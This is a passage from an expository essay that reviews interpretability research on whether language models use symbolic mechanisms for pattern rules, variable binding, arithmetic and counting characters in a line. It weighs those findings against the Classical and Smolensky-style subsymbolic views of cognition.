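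This copying looks like the rule "after A B … A, write B", where A and B are variables. A model that memorised which token follows which would instead need an entry for every pair, or 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) notes that these heads can repeat arbitrary sequences, so they can work on text unlike the training data.

But a transformer keeps each token at its own position from the start, much as NETtalk kept each letter in its own pool of units, so the head only has to find the right position and copy what is there. Nothing inside the head needs to stand for A or B in general.

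With ordinary text, the meaning of the words also matters. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) tested the effect of disabling the 1% or 3% of heads that score highest on the copying test. It concludes that these heads are essential for learning from examples in a prompt, but that their matching there is "fuzzy". Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second kind of induction head that copies whole words by their meaning and also helps translate words. When they disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. Only the token-copying heads, then, work like a rule that copies symbols regardless of their meaning.

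### Inferring a rule from examples

An induction head follows one fixed rule about neighbouring tokens. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B, an open-weight language model, a task in which it had to work out the rule from examples. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a pattern and the beginning of a third. In the ABA pattern, the third word repeats the first, as in "lamp river lamp" and "stone blue stone", so the right continuation of "cat seven" is "cat". In the ABB pattern, the third word repeats the second, so the right continuation is "seven".

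Yang and colleagues chose the words at random so that associations between them could not help, and the model was right 95% of the time. An ordinary induction head can't solve the problem because "seven" has not appeared earlier in the prompt. In 1999, psychologists used patterns of this type to test seven-month-old infants, and argued from the results that human cognition includes symbol processing.

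According to Yang and colleagues, the model solves the task in three stages:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads work at the third word of each example. They attend to the earlier word that matches it and copy that word's place in the example, but not the word itself. In "lamp river lamp", the third word gets a label meaning "first place", or A. In "lamp river river", it gets the label B.
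2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third words of the examples, where the labels are, and predict the label of the next word.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word in the unfinished example that has the predicted label, and copy it.

They compare the third stage to dereferencing, the step in which a program uses a variable to fetch its value.

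To test whether the labels cause the answer, they used interchange interventions on prompts in which the labels differed but the answer was the same:

| Run | Complete examples | Unfinished example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | lamp river lamp, stone blue stone | cat seven | cat |
| ABB | river lamp lamp, blue stone stone | seven cat | cat |
| ABA, with labels copied from the ABB run | lamp river lamp, stone blue stone | cat seven | seven (predicted) |

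Both normal runs produce "cat", so copying the answer itself would change nothing. Copying the label B should make the model repeat the second word of its own unfinished example, which is "seven". The swaps had this effect in early layers at the third words of the examples, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. In another test, Yang and colleagues kept the rule and exchanged the two words of the unfinished example. These swaps took effect in later layers, as the account of the retrieval heads predicts.

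They also disabled the heads of each type, beginning with those that had the largest effects. The probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they instead disabled the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to disable almost every head to get the same drop.

They conclude that the heads are necessary and sufficient for the task, but they use "sufficient" to mean that altering the heads' output changes the answer predictably. This is weaker than showing that these heads could do the task without the others. They ran the swaps on only 20 prompts at a time, all of which the model had answered correctly, and measured how far each swap moved the model's scores towards the predicted answer. These results don't show how often the model would follow the three-stage program exactly.

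The labels depend somewhat on content. When Yang and colleagues compared the heads' outputs across many prompts, the outputs of the first two types of head were alike mainly when the labels were the same, but they were also more alike when the words were the same. A variable in a program keeps no trace of the values it has held, so Yang and colleagues describe the mechanism as an approximate version of their symbolic account. They suggest that this dependence on content may be why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

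They also checked whether symbolic induction heads were ordinary induction heads. A head's score on the random copying test was only weakly correlated with its role in the ABA task (0.13). But its role as a symbolic induction head correlated strongly (0.82) with its role in producing function vectors, which earlier researchers had described as representations of whatever task a prompt demonstrates.

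This is good evidence of variable binding, because the label A leads to "cat" in one prompt and "stone" in another. But the label seems to have no parts. It marks which of two places to copy from, so the model may be using an atomic variable, like the yes-or-no variables in the equality network that Geiger and colleagues studied. To meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's first condition, the model would need a representation of the whole pattern, built from representations of its parts.

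### What makes these heads emerge

Yang and colleagues thought their results counted against the claim that networks need built-in symbolic machinery to reason abstractly. But transformers do have some relevant built-in machinery, such as queries and keys that compare tokens. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch to see whether these mechanisms come from the architecture or the training data.

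Each of their prompts had one complete ABA or ABB example and two further words. Their standard transformer had the same design as GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. It developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two types. Instead, it stored the two words in separate directions and rotated these directions over several layers so that the right word ended up where the output layer reads it. Li and Webb suspect that the other types of head emerge only when there are more rules to choose from.

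To measure how much a network relied on an abstract label, they averaged its activations at the third word over many ABA prompts, and did the same for ABB prompts made from the same words. The difference between the averages should contain the rule and little else. They then added this difference to the activations for new prompts and measured the flip rate, which is how often the network gave the answer that the other rule requires.

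| What Li and Webb varied | Low diversity | High diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Different training prompts | 200: about 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Words in the vocabulary | 100: 5% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 words | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Words that appeared in only one role | All: about 0% | None: 98% |

With only 200 training prompts, the network failed on new prompts, so its low flip rate is unsurprising. In the last row, every word appeared only as an A or only as a B in training, so the network could learn which words were A words without comparing any two words. It was almost perfect on new prompts of the same kind. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, networks with a 100-word vocabulary failed, but those with larger vocabularies still did well.

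This bears on the old objection from Fodor and his allies that a connectionist network can be systematic but doesn't have to be. These transformers had the same architecture and were equally accurate on familiar kinds of prompt, yet only some could handle a word in a new role. Training on varied data can produce this ability, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

Networks with small vocabularies did develop the abstract label if training continued long after they had learned the task, much as the modular-addition network replaced its memorised answers. Model size also mattered. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the standard network's flip rate was 0% when it first became accurate, while that of a network with less than 1% as many parameters was already 96.2%. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut.

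The architecture made little difference. Li and Webb removed several features that might help transformers manipulate symbols, such as the separation of queries, keys and values, and the flip rate stayed at about 90% or above. An MLP with no attention reached 100% in all five runs, although it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer to learn the task.

The result may mean that symbolic mechanisms don't need special machinery. Alternatively, the flip rate may be a weak test, since it shows only that a network represents the rule separately enough from the words for one vector to switch it. A single two-valued variable would be enough for that, and Li and Webb acknowledge that they don't know how the MLP carries out the rest of the process.

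### Looking up variables in a program

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer on a task closer to ordinary programming. Each program had 16 lines that assigned a digit or another variable to a variable, and a final line that asked for the value of one variable. A shortened example is:

p = 4, r = 7, s = p, t = r, u = s. What is u?

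To answer, the model must go from u to s, s to p, and p to 4, while ignoring t and r. Wu and colleagues call this a three-hop program. Their model had 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters, and was trained only on programs that needed one to four hops. It answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly.

It learned the task in three phases:

- For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and got about 12% right.
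- Its accuracy then jumped to 56%. It had learned to give the digit on the first line, or sometimes the one on the second. This works fairly often because long chains tend to start near the top of the program.
- Much later, accuracy rose from 56% to 99% as the model learned to follow chains.

Wu and colleagues ran the training again with other random starting weights and saw the same phases.

They traced the final mechanism with swaps from runs in which the chain started with a different digit. In most programs the value moved along the chain. In the example, the position of "4" on the first line would hold both the name p and the value 4. At the "p" in "s = p", an attention head finds the position with the name p and copies its value, so the "p" position now holds the name s and the value 4. The "s" in "u = s" can then get the value in the same way. Wu and colleagues therefore describe the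 residual stream as addressable memory, in which the name acts as an address and the value is what the model stores there.

The third head in layer 8 took part in both the second and third hops, which suggests the model reuses a general lookup operation rather than learning a separate step for each place in the chain.

Wu and colleagues then found 10 directions in the stream that carried the digit and 26 that carried the variable name. Swapping only the digit directions had the predicted effect 92.17% of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87.08% of the time. These representations are closer to Classical ones than anything in the modular-addition network, because each has two meaningful parts, a name and a value, and a researcher can change either part and usually predict the result.

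The model also did well on combinations of variables and digits that Wu and colleagues had left out of its training data, so the lookup doesn't depend on familiar pairs. It does depend on position, because the model kept the shortcut from the second phase. When the answer was on the first line, it still sent the digit straight to the end of the program in an early layer, and it used the general mechanism only where the shortcut would fail. On programs of 2 to 25 lines, the model remained accurate if the answer was on the second line or later. If the answer was on the first line, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. The shortcut seems to work only at about the length it was trained on, even though the rule for finding a variable's value is the same at any length.

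The model also followed chains of up to 13 hops if the answer was not near the top. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence of a systematic method, but it also means the description above is incomplete. Grant and colleagues proved that if a transformer updates a running result one step at a time, each step needs its own attention layer. A 12-layer model therefore can't pass a value along 13 links this way and must use some other route. If the longest test programs also had 16 assignments, a chain of 13 would leave only three other lines, and so few wrong answers to avoid. Even on four-hop programs, which the model answered correctly, the swaps stopped working after the second link.

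Wu and colleagues found no list in the model of every variable and its current value, such as a person running the program by hand might keep. The best simple probe recovered the value of an assigned variable only 30.87% of the time, and the full set of values 8.90% of the time. They infer that the model tracks only what it needs for the answer, though such a probe would miss information spread over several positions.

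### Linking people to their attributes

Language models trained on ordinary text also have to bind items. Suppose a prompt says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To identify Bob's city, the model has to connect him with Thailand, and this link exists only in the prompt.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models do this by adding the same tag to both members of a pair. They call the tag a binding ID. For pair number k,

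vector for the person = f_E(person) + b_E(k)

vector for the country = f_A(country) + b_A(k)

where b_E(k) and b_A(k) are the two forms of tag k. The model answers a question about Bob by looking for the country whose tag matches his. Unlike a tensor product, which multiplies an item by its role, this scheme adds the two and relies on each word having its own position.

To test the idea, Feng and Steinhardt averaged the difference between the vectors for second and first countries over many prompts. The particular countries cancel out, and the difference between the tags remains. They added this difference to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's, which should exchange the tags. They did the same for the people. The table gives the accuracy of LLaMA-30b, measured against what the prompt originally said:

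| Tags exchanged | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of tags made the model link Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Swapping both sets restored the original links. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

The tags were largely independent of content. The same ones worked for any names and countries, and some worked in other tasks. In prompts with three pairs, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave an accuracy of 0.71 on the capitals task, compared with 0.88 for that task's own tags and 0.33 for guessing. But tags from a task with longer attributes reached only 0.47, and Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task solved by a different mechanism.

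The tags were also continuous. A weighted mixture of two tags was often a valid tag, and if two tags were too similar, the model confused the pairs. In a program, two variable names are either the same or different, so the program is no more likely to confuse x1 with x2 than with x9.

Feng and Steinhardt's prompts had only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists, typically of 20 clauses, on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Other researchers had concluded that models find an item by the position of its clause in the list, such as "the second clause". Gur-Arieh and colleagues thought there might be two more mechanisms and designed pairs of prompts to distinguish all three.

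In the original prompt of one pair, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activations at the last token of the second prompt into the run on the first, at the point just before the model retrieves the answer.

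| Mechanism | What the copied activations would specify | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second clause | jam |
| Lexical | The clause about Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | pie |
| None of these | Nothing relevant | tea |

The reflexive mechanism follows from the way attention can only look back. In "Tim loves tea", the residual stream at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, because tea comes later. The model therefore can't find out who loves tea by searching for a name that carries that information, and first has to work out a pointer to "Tim". Gur-Arieh and colleagues confirmed that this is a pointer and not just the answer, using a second prompt whose answer, "cod", didn't appear in the first. Copying the activations from the second prompt into the first didn't make the model answer "cod", but copying them one layer later did.

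Models used all three mechanisms together. In a list of 20 clauses, position almost entirely controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers there came from nearby clauses, so position still roughly indicated where the answer was. The other two mechanisms were more precise and partly made up for this inaccuracy. Which of them mattered more depended on whether the answer came early or late in its clause.

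Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of the candidate in clause i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the clauses that the three mechanisms select. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ varies with the position in the list. Each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. The weights w come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour, and the lexical and reflexive weights depend on the clause selected.

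They compared the formula's predictions with the probabilities that Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model gave to the candidates. On a scale where 1 means the two sets of probabilities are identical, the formula scored 0.95. A rule that simply picked the clause in the right position scored 0.44, worse than treating all candidates as equally likely (0.50).

Adding a few filler sentences between the clauses changed the results little. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism was weaker, and the positional one was almost useless for the first half of the list, except for the first clause. The researchers suggest that this may explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

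The lexical mechanism alone resembles a Classical rule that finds the clause mentioning Ann and returns what she loves. But the model combines it with two other mechanisms, using weights that depend on the position of the clause and the amount of text. This combination is closer to the soft constraints that Smolensky expected than to a Classical rule. Still, the formula is precise, and some of its terms refer to everyday things such as Ann's clause. The numerical weighting is the subsymbolic part, which has no counterpart in how people would describe the task.

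The imprecision is part of how the model finds an answer, and in these experiments position alone often determined which clause it selected. This makes it harder for a defender of the Classical view to blame the mistakes on an unreliable memory.

### Counts that are almost symbols

The swaps on language models mostly involve words, which are already separate items. Numbers have an order, so they offer another way to test whether a network's variables behave like symbols. Grant and colleagues examined the running counts in their recurrent networks, which are much smaller than language models and handled counts up to 20.

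A count in a program is equally easy to replace whatever its value. In the networks, swaps failed more often when the counts were large or when the old and new counts were far apart. The success rate fell fairly smoothly. Grant and colleagues call such variables "graded" and compare this pattern to people's performance on number tasks, which also depends on the size of the numbers and the distance between them.

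The count was also spread over many units. In one network, the activations of two units closely followed the count, but swapping their activations transferred it only 39.9% of the time. When the task was changed slightly so that the same token served as both an item to count and a response, a rotation no longer isolated a clear count in one type of recurrent network. A more flexible linear map did, with more than 95% of swaps succeeding, but it matched two different counting programs equally well, so it couldn't show which one the network used.

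Part of the gradient may come from the training data. A network passes through 3 every time it counts to 20, so it gets far more practice with small numbers. The data used to find the count had the same imbalance, so the search may just have located large counts less accurately. If the gradient does belong to the network, hardware noise is unlikely to explain it, because the errors depended on the number the network was representing.

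## How do language models add numbers and count characters?

Most people learn a symbolic algorithm for addition at school. To add 36 and 59, they add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Counting the characters in a line of text is even simpler. If language models run symbolic programs, researchers would expect to find them in these tasks. Researchers have mostly found other procedures, which are some of the best evidence for the subsymbolic view. The models they studied range from GPT-J, released in 2021, to Qwen3-4B, released in 2025, so the results may not hold for the larger models of 2026.

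### Neurons that respond to simple patterns

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, gave short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" to GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3. These models read each number up to some limit (1,000 in Llama3-8B) as a single token, so the input doesn't separate the digits.

Nikankin and colleagues first located the circuit by activation patching, one component at a time. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy information about the numbers and the operator to the "=" sign. MLPs in the second half of the network then raise the score of the right answer. The researchers kept this circuit and replaced every other component's output with its average. On a scale from 0 (every component replaced) to 1 (the full model), the right answer's score averaged 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication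 and division. This result shows that they found the right components, but not what those components compute.

Nikankin and colleagues therefore examined the hidden units of the MLPs, usually called neurons. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce correct answers. Many responded to recognisable patterns. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even. Each neuron raises the scores of many answers, but 158 fits more of the active patterns than any other number does, so it gets the highest total score. They call this a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a pattern on their list.

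They ran two experiments to test whether these patterns matter. In the first, disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on prompts that fitted the pattern, and by less on other prompts. In the second, they chose neurons separately for each prompt, using only its numbers and its answer to decide which patterns applied. Disabling these neurons did far more damage than disabling the same number of neurons with patterns that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 of the chosen neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training they examined.

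The heuristics also accumulated gradually during Pythia's training. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign of the sudden change seen in modular addition, where a general procedure replaced a memorised table.

They concluded that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor simple memorisation. They acknowledge that they defined the categories of heuristics themselves and that models which read numbers digit by digit might work differently. Another difficulty is that even a compact algorithm can look like a collection of unrelated patterns if we describe it one neuron at a time.

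### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the vectors that represent numbers rather than from the neurons. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

They found that a model's vector for a number is close to a combination of nine quantities. One is the number itself, which grows along a straight line. The other eight are the cosines and sines that give its position on four circles, which it goes round once every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps respectively. A circle stretched along a line is a helix, so they call the structure a generalised helix.

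To add two numbers on such a structure, a network can add their angles, as the small networks trained on modular addition do. For 36 + 59 the angles are:

| Steps per turn | 36 | 59 | Sum | What the sum's angle shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95, or 95 plus a multiple of 100 |

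As in the small networks, one circle separates answers that are close together on another. For example, 94 and 95 are 3.6° apart on the last circle but on opposite sides of the first. The straight line separates sums such as 25 and 125, which have the same position on every circle.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by changing the first number in a prompt and then restoring that number's original vector. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 8.34. Restoring only the helix version of the vector raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a general-purpose summary, also made of nine numbers, and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no meaningful effect.

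In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert it into scores for the possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe this as the clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the angles. They found helices for the two numbers before that step and a helix for the sum after it, but the pizza procedure would also turn the first two helices into the third. The helix for the sum had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models.

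At first this seems to contradict the bag of heuristics, yet both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest how the two accounts might fit together. They modelled the input to each important neuron in GPT-J as a sum of waves that depend on a, b and a + b and repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. Consider a neuron whose input is

cos(36° × (a + b − 5)) − 0.9

and whose non-linear function turns negative numbers into zero. The cosine is 1 when the sum ends in 5 and 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6. The neuron is therefore active only for sums that end in 5, which makes it one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics. If the input is cos(3.6° × (a + b − 92)) − 0.95, the neuron is active for sums from 87 to 97 (and, without help from the straight line, from 187 to 197). It is then a heuristic for a range.

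For addition, the two studies largely describe the same neurons at different levels of detail. The helix account is simpler and explains why so many patterns involve evenness or the last digit, but it is less complete. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to the top neurons with their formulas, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. The helix also did worse than the general-purpose summary on multiplication and integer division, whereas the heuristics account covers all four operations. In April 2026, *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* still described a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic as an open problem.

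### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces a single sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, the researchers trained a replacement for the model's MLPs with 30 million artificial units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. They diagrammed which features excited which others, then tested the result by changing the corresponding activity in the original model. They say this method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even their successful diagrams simplify what the model does.

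For 36 + 59 they found two main pathways, which work at the same time:

1. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
2. The other finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and ending in 9 excite a feature for that pair of digits, which leads to "the sum ends in 5".

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model gets the right tens digit without carrying a 1, because the estimate already reflects the full size of both numbers. The estimate can be off by several units and still give the right answer, but if it were 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the model would be wrong by ten.

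A simple unit can't detect "the sum ends in 5" in one step, since its input is just a total of contributions from the two numbers. Suppose it were active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The sums 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 involve the same four contributions, so their combined input is the same. The unit would therefore have to be active for at least one of them as well, although they equal 4 and 6. A network can avoid this by using what is in effect a lookup table, with separate units for pairs of digits, and then combining the pairs that have the same result.

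Lindsey and colleagues found that the model reuses the table. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether the heuristic neurons stay the same when a problem appears in symbols, text or code.

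When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They also traced the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before, with no carrying. They think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. A model's claim to have used a symbolic algorithm is therefore poor evidence that it did.

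A model can also explain a procedure correctly but fail to follow it. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 correctly explained how to compare decimals but claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Zhang argues that transformer layers cannot perform exact symbolic operations and can only approximate them by fitting patterns. This is hard to reconcile with the work of Smolensky and colleagues, who compiled symbolic programs into transformers that run them exactly. The argument is more plausible as a claim about what training on ordinary text tends to produce.

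### A carry that comes in fractions

Nikankin and colleagues warned that models might add differently if they handle one digit at a time. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *The Shape of Addition*. They gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers, and examined its activations as it produced each digit of the answer.

The model writes the answer from left to right, whereas people add from right to left. It therefore needs the carry into each column before it has written the columns that produce the carry. Take 123 + 392 + 136. The hundreds digits add up to 5, the tens digits to 14 and the units digits to 11. The amount flowing into the hundreds column is

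Φ = 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

The carry is the whole-number part, 1, so the hundreds digit is 5 + 1 = 6 and the answer is 651. Each additional column to the right would add its total divided by the next power of ten.

Wen and colleagues found traces of the school algorithm in the model's last layer. Activations formed ten clusters, one for each output digit, and within each cluster they separated according to whether the carry was 0, 1 or 2. But the activations also varied smoothly with Φ. When Φ was near 0.9, they lay closer to the next digit's cluster than when Φ was near 0.1, although the carry is 0 in both cases. The researchers conclude that the representation is "not purely symbolic" and propose that the model estimates Φ with some random error, then rounds down to get the carry.

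This explains the kind of mistakes the model makes. If Φ is 0.98 and the estimate is 1.01, the model carries 1 instead of 0 and writes a digit that is one too high. Errors should therefore be frequent when Φ is near a whole number and rare in between, and Wen and colleagues observed this pattern. Much of their evidence comes from reading activations, which doesn't by itself show that the model uses what they read. But small probes could often recover the right digit even when the model wrote the wrong one, and a method that checked the column total against Φ corrected many errors. *Close enough?* (October 2026) investigates whether noisy carries also explain mistakes in multiplication.

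### Counting the characters in a line

Many documents in a language model's training data have lines of limited width, so a model has to predict when a line will end. The obvious program counts the characters in the line so far, subtracts the count from the width, and starts a new line if the next word is longer than what remains. A model receives tokens, not characters, so it also has to account for each token's length.

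Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line in text with lines of 15 to 150 characters. They found that it represents every quantity the obvious program would use: the count so far, the line width, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word. These are everyday concepts, unlike the frequencies in the modular-addition network. The model differs from the program in how it represents these quantities and what it does with them.

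The model represents the count as a position on a curve that twists through six dimensions. Neighbouring counts have similar vectors, as neighbouring numbers do on a circle. Gurnee and colleagues can also describe the curve with ten features, each active over a range of counts. At a count of 50, the feature for roughly 35 to 55 and the one for roughly 45 to 65 are both active. This resembles the relation between the bag of heuristics and the helix, since a set of overlapping detectors and a curve can describe the same activations. They say that the feature description breaks the computation into many small pieces, which they call a "complexity tax".

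To detect the end of a line, the model uses attention heads that compare the current count with the width, which it stores at earlier line breaks. Each head rotates one curve so that it lines up with the other at a certain offset. A simplified version with a single circle shows how this works. Put the count i at an angle of 2° × i and the width k at 2° × k. If the head rotates the count forward by 5 characters, the match between its query and key is

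cos(2° × (k − i − 5))

With a width of 50, this is 1 when the count is 45, 0.87 when it is 30, and 0.17 when it is 5. The head therefore attends most strongly to the earlier line break when five characters remain, and the same rotation works for other widths. If the model represented both quantities on a straight line, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

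A single attention head gives an ambiguous result. One head, for example, produced similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining on the line. The model resolves the ambiguity by adding the outputs of several heads with different offsets. It then represents the characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

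To test the count, Gurnee and colleagues took a line that had reached 42 characters and replaced the six dimensions of the activations that represent the count with their average values for other counts. This changed whether the model started a new line. Deleting those dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

The count is an estimate from the start. Heads in the first layer roughly multiply the number of tokens in the line by four, the average length of a token, and then correct for tokens longer or shorter than average. Probes that read the count after the second layer were typically off by 5 characters. The researchers also constructed "visual illusions", strings of characters that disrupt the counting mechanism by attracting its attention. A program that counted each character would still count these strings correctly.

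In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same mechanism in open-weight models, including Llama3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-8B and Pythia-410m. Their group, T-Tech, reports that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks.

### How a Classical theorist might reply

A lookup table is also a symbolic device, since a Classical program can store the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. The table in Claude 3.5 Haiku takes its two digits from separate features and works for journal references as well as sums, so it behaves much like a rule that applies whatever the context. This symbolic interpretation is reasonable for the last digit, but it fits the other pathway less well. That pathway combines "near 36" and "near 60" to get "near 92", using features that overlap and have fuzzy boundaries, and nothing in it corresponds to a 3 in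 the tens column.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition also allows the heuristics to run in parallel. We could write each neuron as a rule, such as "if the result is between 150 and 180, raise the scores of those numbers". But several rules usually apply at once, and their strengths determine which answer the model gives. Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, although they had expected it to fail when too few heuristics matched. The total contribution to the right answer's score was slightly smaller in the problems it got wrong. The numerical weights therefore explain the mistakes at least in part, while a list of the rules that apply does not.

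Wen and colleagues' account of the carry seems easier for a Classical theorist to accept. "Work out 1.51 and drop everything after the decimal point" is a definite procedure in everyday terms, but the model follows it only approximately. The account needs an error term, which predicts how often the model will fail at a given Φ but not which sums it will get wrong. The error comes from how the weights estimate Φ, not from the hardware. Smolensky expected this kind of imprecision in descriptions at the conceptual level.

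The best evidence for a symbolic program comes from how models use addition in larger problems. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B adds with concepts that repeat in cycles of lengths such as 7, 12 or 24. To find the month five months after October, Llama uses its ordinary base-10 addition to get 15 (10 + 5), then converts 15 to March. A model could instead add angles on a circle of 12 and get March directly. The small modular-addition networks have no intermediate sum like Llama's. Llama's procedure resembles a program that calls the same "add" instruction for several purposes, although that instruction works with waves. The study covered only this model. A Classical theorist could accept the helix as the way the model implements one basic operation, but the errors inside that operation would still need an explanation in terms of the weights.

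A model may also use a different procedure when it writes out its working. If it adds one column at a time and writes down each carry, the carry becomes a token that is either 0 or 1, not an in-between value such as 0.98. Later steps can read that token instead of estimating the carry again. Zhang gives the example of working out 23 × 17 as 23 × 10 = 230, 23 × 7 = 161 and 230 + 161 = 391, which replaces one hard calculation with three easier ones. A symbolic program may describe the written procedure very well, but the model still has to calculate each entry, such as 23 × 7, inside the network, and the written steps don't show how.

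## How much of a network's behaviour does a symbolic description leave out?

Smolensky's 1988 paper named three ways a description of a network in everyday concepts can fall short. It may be incomplete, covering only some aspects of the processing; informal, describing complex behaviour only in qualitative terms; or imprecise, relying on approximations or ideal conditions. His hypothesis 8c implies that usable conceptual-level descriptions of skilled processing will generally have at least one of these faults. Researchers have since described many circuits in everyday terms and often measured how well the descriptions fit, so we can check those descriptions for the same faults.

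### Smolensky's own examples

Smolensky gives the example of a network he built with Riley to answer questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance increases. One set of units represents whether each quantity goes up, goes down or stays the same. Each unit in another set represents a combination of changes that the laws of physics allow. The network's knowledge of Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance, is spread over many of these units rather than held in one. The network's units change their values hundreds of times before it settles on an answer, and parts of the answer become fixed in almost the same order in which a rule-based program would deduce them.

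If the question is well posed and the network has unlimited time, it always gives the right answer. The laws of physics then describe its competence, or what it does under ideal conditions, but its performance in practice can differ. Given contradictory information, the network satisfies as many of the laws as it can and breaks the others. Smolensky contrasted this with strict rule-based programs, which may deduce nothing from too little information and anything at all from a contradiction.

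His other main example is a network with 40 units for features of rooms, such as having a ceiling or containing a toilet. Its connections come from statistics on how people describe rooms. The network, given that a room has a ceiling and an oven, infers that it also has a coffee cup but no fireplace. It behaves as if it had stored descriptions of typical bathrooms, offices and other rooms, but it has no units for these room types. A "bathroom" is a combination of features that fit together better than similar combinations do. Smolensky called descriptions of the network in terms of room types informal and perhaps only metaphorical.

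He could see where these descriptions failed because he and his colleagues had designed the networks. With trained networks, researchers have to measure the failures.

### Incomplete: the indirect-object circuit

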